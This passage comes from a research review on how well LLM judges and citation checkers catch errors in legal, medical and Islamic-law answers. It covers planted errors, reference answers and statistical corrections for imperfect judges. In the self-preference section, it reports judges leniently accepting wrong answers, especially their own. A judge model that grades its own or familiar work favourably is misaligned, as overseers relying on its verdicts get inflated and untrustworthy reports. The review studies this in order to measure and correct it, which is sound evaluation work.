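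A simple text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the claim included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

Verma then told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. With these instructions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, but the share of sound citations it flagged rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious in general, not more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate tripled to 36.4%, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the sound citations.

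Some of the planted errors may not be errors, because the new page may also support the claim. A model that accepts such a citation is right but loses credit. Three legal analysts judged 23 citations from each dataset without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma also tried having a language model write subtler errors, but the model often altered text that belonged to other citations.

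### Contradicted claims and missing ones

A court opinion may contradict a claim or not mention it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested these two cases separately and gave the models the whole opinion to read. Its test set, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions by New York's highest court. The claims imitate the short explanations lawyers put in brackets after a citation.

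A language model wrote 849 supported claims and then altered them in seven ways. Four of the changes contradict the opinion: swapping a name, reversing the outcome, changing a condition, and attributing the majority's view to a dissent, or a dissent's view to the majority. The other three add a precedent the court never cited, an argument it never discussed, or a plausible detail the opinion doesn't give, such as the length of a defendant's sentence. In the finished set, a quarter of the claims are supported by the opinion, half contradict it, and a quarter are missing from it.

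Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across the seven models, the checkers accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the missing ones. Llama accepted almost half of the missing claims. Uncited precedents were the hardest to catch, with an average accuracy of 72%, while changed conditions were the easiest, at 97%.

These scores are much higher than those on LePhantomCite, but the task is easier. The model gets one claim and the right document, so it doesn't have to find the citations or search for the opinions. The researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash to build the set, which may have helped that model come first.

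Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. One describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion doesn't use those words, but it says the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. The researchers labelled the claim as missing from the opinion and blamed the models for relying on outside knowledge. Their label is defensible if only the opinion's own words count. But a New York lawyer would probably accept the claim, so it is a poor example of a model error.

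### Replaced documents and incomplete records

A citation can pass all these checks and still point to a text that is no longer in force. Shah and colleagues tested whether LLM judges detect this, using 48 internet standards that later ones had replaced. They gave the judge a question, an answer citing one standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of that standard and a related one. The judge had to assess whether the answer was valid on the date in the question.

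RFC 6312, a document on mobile networks from July 2011, lasted only a month before RFC 6342 replaced it. The researchers built four kinds of test item around each such pair:

| Item | Standard cited | Date in the question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 | October 2026 | Invalid |
| Control | RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Valid |
| Date control | RFC 6312 | before RFC 6342 existed | Valid |
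| Decoy | an older standard from another pair, which a newer one updated but didn't replace | after the update | Valid |

A judge that rejects every old standard will fail the date controls, and one that rejects any standard with a newer related one will fail the decoys. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was hardly taking the date into account. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five.

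A fault counts as caught only if the judge's stated reason is that the cited standard has been replaced. This rule also makes false alarms easier to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never on the grounds that the cited standard was out of force.

Organisations often give a judge an amendment record, which lists the documents that have replaced others. With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. That isn't much of an achievement, because a program that just looked up each standard in the record would catch them all. The researchers therefore deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The judges still had the texts of both standards. These are the numbers of faults they caught out of those 24:

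| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did better without the record. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two halves overlap and cover only 36 standards in total. The phrase "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but it lowered the scores almost as much as the false "in force" did.

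In most misses, the judge approved the answer without raising any problem. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges rarely or never chose it.

Following the record isn't unreasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested it might be incomplete. It also prevented false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected eight of the 48 decoys when it had only the texts, and none when it had the record. With the warning, three of the judges caught most of the errors that the record had led them to miss, but GPT-5.5 again rejected eight decoys.

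### What this suggests for statutes and guidelines

Legal and medical records have gaps too, because consolidated versions of a law can lag behind its amendments and a hospital may be slow to register a new guideline. Suppose a hospital's list still shows Norland's 2019 guideline as current. A judge given this list might approve the old 20 mg dose, even with the 2026 edition in its prompt. The hospital could test this by deleting the entries for some known replacements from its list and checking whether the judge still catches the outdated answers.

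But the 48 documents were internet standards, not statutes or guidelines, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those. A new internet standard usually replaces the whole of an old one, often with the same title and a similar abstract. A legislature may change one section of a law and leave the rest in force, and Shah and colleagues didn't test partial amendments. The judges also did worse when the titles differed. Given only the texts, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 30 of the 33 replacements with nearly identical titles, but 7 of the 15 others.

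The researchers had first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, where no official record of amendments existed. An AI system helped build the answer key, but human reviewers reached a different outcome in 18 of 60 candidate cases. They also confirmed only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked. The researchers decided not to use these results as evidence. Planting errors removes the need for an expert answer only if someone already knows which text was in force on which date.

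### Planted errors and natural ones

Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a checker's score reflects both the checker and the test set. A checker that scores well on planted errors may therefore not do well on the errors that models make on their own.

*HalluScoring 2026*, a competition on Arabic question answering, used natural errors, which took a lot of work to label. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the competition's two datasets. Specialists wrote the questions, verified the reference answers and reviewed 4,000 answers from the Arabic model Fanar. They marked and explained every false passage, and other reviewers checked their work. An answer counted as hallucinated even if only a supporting date or quotation was false. By this standard, 1,789 answers were hallucinated. Planted errors would have saved this labelling work, but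 they couldn't have shown how often Fanar makes mistakes.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports a large drop in scores between the development data and the final test. Each system's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a sound one, where 50% is chance. The team REGLAT, which won the task on new questions, scored 94.13% on the development data but 77.17% on the test. The development data mixed two datasets, while the test used only one of them, whose creators had selected questions that tend to trigger hallucinations.

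The drop shows that even a checker tested on natural errors may do much worse on a different set of questions. It isn't evidence that planted errors are easier to find, because both sets of answers contained natural errors. The scores can't be compared with those on LePhantomCite, because the organisers banned search tools, limited models to 13 billion parameters and required systems to judge each answer without seeing a source.

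*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using a detector that measures how close an answer is in meaning to its source. The detector raised no false alarms when the researchers created errors by swapping answers between questions, but it flagged every sound answer in HaluEval, a set with subtler errors. The subtlety of the errors may matter more than their origin. The paper presents the result as a contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations, but Bekhouche and colleagues describe HaluEval as partly automatically generated.

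In another experiment, training on planted errors worked quite well. The detector in *HalluPeer* (2026), trained on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, found all 20 genuine hallucinations that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews. However, it also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only about one flag in 14 was right. With only 20 errors to find, a detector that misses one error in ten on average would still have about a 12% chance of finding them all.

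Planted errors can make a checker look better or worse than it is, even within one test. In LePhantomCite, the made-up reporters probably inflate the scores. But the misquotations may lower the scores, because they change only a word or two and are probably harder to spot than the fabricated quotations in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

LePhantomCite could help measure this effect because its misrepresented holdings include about 258 that models wrote unprompted and about 158 that the researchers planted. Liu and colleagues report a single recall figure for the two kinds combined. Separate figures would show whether checkers catch a larger share of the planted ones.

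## Judging answers when no expert has written the correct one

Researchers who plant errors in a text can label those errors without an expert, but this covers only the mistakes they thought to plant. Grading a model's own answers to new questions usually requires reference answers, and few exist.

### Why reference answers are scarce

Experts need a lot of time to write correct answers. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers. Each pair took about an hour to write and check, so the whole set took roughly a month of one person's working time. The professionals then graded 960 model answers to these questions, three times each.

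In law, someone has to read an answer to grade it, even when a reference solution exists. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, explains that two adequate solutions can differ substantially in wording. A program therefore can't grade a solution by counting the words it shares with the reference.

Reference answers also go out of date when a legislature amends a statute or a medical body revises a guideline. Later models may train on published answers and then score well from memory. To avoid this, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had Thai bar examiners write three new questions and answers for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) before anyone sat the test. The researchers have since released the whole set, so it will be weaker evidence about future models.

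Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

### One answer, three marks

Even with a sound reference answer, experts can disagree about what mark an answer deserves. In the Thai study, three examiners each gave the same 15 exam answers a mark out of 10. Each examiner had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation. One question depended on whether a director's act binds the company when the other party acted in good faith. A candidate reached the right conclusion but argued only from the general rule in Section 1023, without naming Section 1023/1, the exception that decides the case. The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8.

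All three examiners agreed that the conclusion was right. Under the regulation, a right conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 points if it is good. The regulation doesn't specify how to score an answer that omits the decisive section. The strict examiner in effect refused credit for a correct conclusion without its legal basis, much as an auditor might refuse to count a true statement of law that has no supporting citation.

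Two other answers had the same omission, and the same examiner gave them 1 and 2 while the other two examiners gave 6 to 7. This examiner wasn't especially harsh on the remaining 12 answers, averaging 5.5 compared with 6.3 and 6.1 for the other two.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 language models mark the 15 answers using the same materials. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave average marks in or near the lenient examiners' range, and three gave averages between the lenient and strict marks. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, but no model consistently reproduced the strict marks.

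Three disputed answers to one question show why agreement among judges is poor evidence of validity, though they can't show how common such splits are. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.77 for their three main models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The models agreed more because they nearly all took one side of a question that the regulation leaves open, not because they were better at marking in general. A researcher who picks the judge that best matches the examiners' average will also end up with the majority's reading.

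### Four valid answers to one question

In Islamic law, experts may disagree without either side being wrong. The four major Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) count as equally valid, but their rulings can differ. For example, praying the five daily prayers in congregation is a communal obligation in the Shafi'i school, a recommendation in the Maliki school and an individual obligation in the Hanbali school.

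*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 multiple-choice questions in which each option is the ruling of a different school of Islamic law, so all four are right. Grading against one school would count the other three as errors, so the researchers record how often a model picks each school. Picking each one 25% of the time indicates no preference, but a model that guessed at random would get the same result, so an even split isn't evidence that the model knows the rulings. An uneven split matters because a follower of the Maliki school who gets Hanbali answers may adopt rulings that their school doesn't endorse.

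Where schools of Islamic law disagree, a question can still have a single correct answer if it names the school, as in "What is the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer?" The benchmark includes 820 questions of this kind. Language models, rather than experts, produced the answers by extracting rulings from an encyclopedia of the four schools' law, and another model checked them against the text. A professor of comparative jurisprudence then reviewed 213 of the 4,000 law questions, approved 207, asked for minor changes to three and rejected three. If that sample is representative, about 56 of the 4,000 questions contain serious errors. Because only one person reviewed the sample, we can't tell how many more errors a second reviewer would have found.

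### Judges that can't answer the question

Without a reference answer, an LLM judge has to rely on its own knowledge. To measure how well this works, Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions to their finance questions and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Human experts marked the answers correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with one written by a human.

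The researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly when it took the test itself. These are the values of Cohen's kappa between two of the judges and the experts:

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
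| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's grades were little better than chance when it had no reference answer and had got the question wrong itself. Writing its own reference first didn't help, because that reference was wrong too. It graded answers to the same questions well when it had a human reference. The much smaller Qwen model also agreed with the experts more closely when using human references than GPT-4o did when using its own.

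A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, expert-approved versions of its answers worked almost as well as human-written references. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no reference. Checking a model's answer usually takes less time than writing one, but it saves the least time on hard questions because the model is wrong more often. GPT-4o got about a third of the finance questions wrong.

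*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the question before it can grade the answer. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 70% of a set of four-option questions, picks one of the three wrong options at random on the rest, and accepts only answers that match its own. It will accept 70% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

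The 10% figure holds only if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge and the model it grades have learned the same outdated dose, the judge will accept that wrong answer every time. The explanation also applies only to questions with a single answer, and only when the judge has no rubric or other evidence.

### Too generous or too strict

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested LLM judges in three languages with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts, and human labels on part of the data showed that these changes were generally improvements. The 85% figure is the maximum, so it doesn't show how often a typical judge is wrong. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency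 in judges that rate answers on a scale. Their ratings clustered near the top, and the same answer could get different ratings on different runs.

Not every judge is generous. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about research on solar cells, where a program had computed the right answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy the judge reported |
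|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

These figures imply that about 20% of the answers were correct. Without a reference, Qwen3-8B reported about three times that share, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported 23.0%. Claude's overall rate was close only by luck, because it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers and accepted enough wrong ones to make up for them. Anyone who used its individual verdicts, for instance to decide which answers to show to patients, would have discarded many good answers.

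Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the error for each judge and task. Kranti and Vajjala recommend first grading a sample with reference answers and trusting the judge without them only if the results are reliable.

### Using the source in place of a reference

For questions about an authoritative text, the text itself may be available even if no expert has written an answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), researchers at the company Hosho, tested how much seeing the source helps a judge. They changed only what the judge saw, and used general benchmarks rather than legal or medical ones.

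One of their examples shows how access to the source can change a judge's verdict. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second storey to a home. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to work out a figure. Given only this answer, a judge found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Given the passages as well, the judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

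Showing a judge the source document improved its accuracy far more than using a more expensive model did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the judges' accuracy differed by no more than 0.022 in either condition.

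Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the document, the judge wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, down from 43% without it. The benefit nearly disappeared for summaries of long documents in another dataset, where balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. This suggests that giving a judge an entire act or court ruling may not help much.

Selecting the right passages may help. On a set of answers based on retrieved passages, a judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% for a judge given all the text. It also raised slightly more false alarms (3.73 per sound answer against 3.36). Giving the judge the wrong document led to more false alarms (20.9 per sound answer) than giving it none (12.4). A hospital could therefore get worse judgments by retrieving the wrong guideline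 than by retrieving nothing.

### When a correct reference makes grading worse

If the source helps and a reference helps, giving the judge both seems sensible. Kumar and colleagues found that this depends on the task. They tested one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on news summaries and on questions with a single correct answer. The scores are balanced accuracies:

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
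|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the summaries, adding a correct, human-written reference undid most of the improvement from giving the judge the article. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it had both the article and the reference.

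A reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries. If an article reports a fire, its cause and the cost of the damage, the reference may mention only the fire and its cause. A judge that relies on the reference will then flag a sentence about the cost, even though the sentence is faithful to the article. Single-answer questions don't have this problem, because every correct answer has to agree with the reference.

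The same distinction applies to questions about the invented Norland guideline. "What daily dose does Norland recommend for a man of 40 with Marlow's disease?" has one answer, 10 mg, so a reference answer will help a judge grade responses. "What does Norland advise about ostrivane?" has many acceptable answers, so if the reference covers only adults under 75, a judge could mark down a response that correctly adds the 5 mg dose for older patients.

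The result for summaries comes from one collection and one judge, although two repeat runs gave almost the same scores. The single-answer result was exploratory, and part of the reference's advantage there arises because a correct answer largely repeats the reference. Wrong answers don't have this overlap, and the judge caught 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the source. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which used other judges, supports the distinction between these two kinds of task. A reference brought the small model Kev-4B close to much larger judges on questions with checkable answers. On a test of following precise instructions, which many responses can satisfy, its accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

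### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. For one question about a goalkeeper, they changed the reference from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Jens Lehmann". They told the judge to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted "Lehmann" and rejected "Buffon".

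When randomly chosen answers replaced the references for science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. Most judges erred mainly by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. These errors almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the task. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its accuracy loss on these questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

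Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results are more encouraging. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The random replacements could also be absurd, such as a person who never played football for the goalkeeper question. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points.

A judge could reject a genuine revision to an authoritative text in the same way, even with the correct reference in its prompt. The models with the most up-to-date knowledge would then get the worst scores. Judges in the experiment overruled the reference less often on facts that change quickly, so the riskiest case is probably a recent change to a rule that had stood for decades.

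Judges can also follow a reference too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to software tools. When the researchers put a wrong value into the reference, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. This is consistent with the goalkeeper experiment, because a judge can't remember a value that exists only in one agent's task and so has nothing to check the reference against. Judges would probably also miss an error in the reference for an obscure hadith.

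### Favouring their own answers and sharing mistakes

Judges tend to be easier on answers they wrote themselves. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, judges were on average more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, whatever kind of reference they had. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written the reference itself, and smaller when a human had written it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant preference of this kind when judges had reference answers.

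A judge model may show self-preference, favouring its own answers, because it has learned something false and so both gives the wrong answer and accepts it. Style may also contribute. According to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), judges favour text that is familiar to them, including text from other model families. Researchers could separate these causes by having a different model reword the judge's wrong answers in that model's style. If the judge still accepted them, the cause would be the false information it had learned and not the wording.

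Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and a panel of several judges should reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks. Neither helps with mistakes that all the judges make. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, all three will accept a false claim 0.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, all three will accept it 20% of the time, and the panel will be no better than one judge.

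Real judges' errors are partly correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge had made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded by rubrics. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of three judges without references unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims. With trusted evidence, the same panel accepted none. Zero out of 190 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, but the evidence clearly helped in a way that adding more judges of the same kind would not.

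*GPBam* includes a simple check for judges that grade very badly. Along with the real exam answers, its three judges grade the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives a good mark to either of the last two is not grading the answer's legal content. Passing these checks doesn't show that a judge can handle nearly correct answers, which are harder to grade.

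### Grading Islamic essays without references

Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, tried to grade religious writing without reference answers. They took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars and had GPT-4o, the Islamic assistant Ansari, and the Arabic model Fanar each write an essay on every title. Two automated agents then graded the 150 essays.

The first agent used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a tool for looking up Qur'anic verses and two for searching the web. It classified each reference as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted, and scored the essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including Islamic accuracy and use of citations. The second agent used the same tools to compare the three essays on each topic, and named the best and worst on several criteria.

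| System | Average score, all criteria | Islamic accuracy, scored | Islamic accuracy, times named best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.93 | 8 of 50 |
| Ansari | 3.79 | 3.68 | 42 of 50 |
| Fanar | 3.04 | 2.76 | 0 of 50 |

Both agents placed Fanar last, but they placed different systems first for accuracy. The difference of 0.11 between the top two average scores is small enough to be chance. The 42 to 8 split is too large to be chance, but an agent that has to name a winner every time can turn a slight, consistent difference into a large margin. Neither point explains why the agents differed on accuracy. It is impossible to tell which agent was right without scholars' grades for the same essays.

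The only validation was a review by one human evaluator, who saw no need for changes. Mushtaq and colleagues describe it as a sanity check and give no measure of agreement. An evaluator who reads an agent's reasons before judging is also more likely to accept them than one who grades the essay first. Another weakness is that o3 and GPT-4o come from the same company. The researchers hid which system had written each essay, but a judge can favour familiar text without knowing its source. The first agent ranked GPT-4o first, which could reflect such a bias or a real advantage.

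The method is sound for checking the essays' references, because looking up a verse gives a definite answer about its wording. The score for Islamic accuracy, however, also depends on o3's view of theology and law. For future work, the researchers propose panels of three to five scholars from different schools for each topic. Even having two scholars grade 30 of the essays without seeing the agents' verdicts would help a great deal, if the researchers published how often the scholars agreed with each other and with each agent.

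### What a source can settle

Some questions about an answer need only the right passage and a careful reader. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, two of the paper's authors graded answers with the official answer and the relevant legal texts in front of them. Their kappa was 0.88, and the researchers report that the task didn't require specialised legal expertise. Other questions remain open however carefully someone reads. The Norland guideline provides examples of both:

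| Question | Can the guideline settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does Norland advise offering 10 mg to adults under 75? | Yes, the recommendation gives the dose and the age. |
| Did the answer omit the exception for pregnancy? | Yes, if the grader sees the whole recommendation. |
| Should the answer have warned a patient with kidney disease? | No, the recommendation doesn't mention kidney disease. A clinician has to decide. |
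| Does "Marlow's disease" include patients without symptoms? | Only if the guideline defines the term. |
| Should a doctor in another country follow Norland? | No, that depends on local practice and the patient. |

The two questions about omission need different graders. A judge can compare an answer with the source to check whether it leaves out a printed exception. If a warning isn't in the source, that comparison can't show that it is missing, and only someone who knows the patient and the drug can decide whether it should have been included.

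Interpretation is harder still, because people can disagree about what the same text means, as the justices did over one sentence in *Pulsifer*. Before that decision, an LLM judge with the statute in its prompt could have chosen either reading and quoted the statute in support. The decision settled the question, so an LLM judge given only the statute afterwards would have lacked the text that determines the correct answer.

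Experts can often settle such points once for many answers. The Thai Bar Council could add a line to its regulation that caps the mark for an answer that omits the decisive section. A researcher can name the school of law, the jurisdiction and the date in the question, and a clinician can list the warnings that any answer about a drug must include. These decisions take far less time than writing a reference for every question, and a judge can apply them to thousands of answers. Experts still have to grade a sample of those answers to find out how often the judge misapplies the rules and to provide the labels needed to correct for its errors statistically.

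## Estimating error rates from imperfect judges and few expert labels

Researchers can correct an LLM judge's estimate of the error rate by using expert grades for a sample of the answers, though they still don't know which of the judge's verdicts on the other answers are wrong. The simplest correction comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

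### How a judge's mistakes distort the rate

When a judge flags claims as unsupported, its flags include the real errors it catches and the sound claims it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 would flag 10% of the claims of a model that made no errors, and only 85% of the claims of a model that got everything wrong. Its false positives and missed errors cancel out only when 40% of the claims are wrong, so it overestimates error rates below 40% and underestimates those above.

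Multiplying out the right-hand side gives:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this judge flags 20% of a model's claims, the true error rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13%. Out of 1,000 claims, 133 are wrong, and the judge flags 113 of them. It also flags 87 of the 867 correct claims, for a total of 200 flags, or 20%.

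Statisticians call the divisor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Dividing by a low J magnifies any error in the inputs. GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 0.70 as a judge on FACTS Grounding gives a J of 0.40, so a one-point error in the flagged rate would become a 2.5-point error in the corrected rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. When GPT-4.1-mini picked the winners, the raw win rates differed from those based on users' votes for all six models. The researchers then measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on 10% of the votes and applied the formula, which brought the average error close to zero.

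### A corrected rate doesn't correct the flags

The formula recovers the overall rate, but each flag is as doubtful as before, and precision still falls as errors become rarer. For the invented judge:

| Claims that are wrong | Claims the judge flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 13.8% | 31% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 68% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 85% |

The judge is useful for deciding what to read first, even when only 5% of all claims are wrong and only 31% of the claims it flags are wrong. An expert who checked only the flagged claims would read about 138 out of 1,000 and find 42 or 43 of the 50 errors. But deleting every flagged claim would remove more than twice as many correct claims as wrong ones.

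### When sensitivity and specificity don't carry over

Reusing one measurement of a judge's error rates for every later model would save a lot of expert time, but it works only if the judge errs at the same rates on each model's answers. There are good reasons to doubt this. In the PARCEL test on New York court decisions, checkers accepted 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the opinion but 15.4% of the claims that weren't in it. Their sensitivity would therefore be about 0.96 for a model that only contradicts its sources and 0.85 for one that only adds unsupported details.

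Small changes in specificity affect the estimated error rate even more when errors are rare. Suppose the hypothetical judge's specificity is 0.90 on medical answers but 0.85 on legal ones, and it flags 20% of a model's legal claims. The formula gives an error rate of 13% with the medical specificity and 7% with the legal one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to different models can produce a larger error than leaving the judge's verdicts uncorrected. The study compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity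 put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excludes Gemma's true lead.

Measuring the judge separately on each model avoided the false certainty, but with a J so close to zero, the formula's interval ran from 63 points behind to 53 points ahead. Checking beforehand whether J differed between the models would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

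Changing a judge's prompt can also change its error rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of worked examples in the judge's prompt. When most examples showed accepted answers, the judge accepted more answers, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Examples that mostly showed rejections had no comparable effect. Researchers who edit a judge's prompt therefore need to remeasure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

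### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades many items, experts grade a random few, and the researcher subtracts the judge's average error on those few from its overall rate. If a verdict is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a sound one, the estimator is:

estimated rate = judge's flagged rate on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict) on the expert sample

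Suppose the invented judge flags 400 of 2,000 claims, or 20%. Experts grade another 200 claims, drawn at random from the same model's answers, and find 30 wrong. The judge flags 26 of those errors, misses 4 and wrongly flags 17 sound claims. It therefore flags 43 claims in the sample, 13 more than the experts found wrong. That excess is 6.5% of the sample, so the estimated error rate is 20% − 6.5% = 13.5%.

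The experts found errors in 15% of their sample. The estimate is lower because the judge flagged 21.5% of that sample but 20% of the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to have a slightly higher error rate.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimated rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the expert sample)

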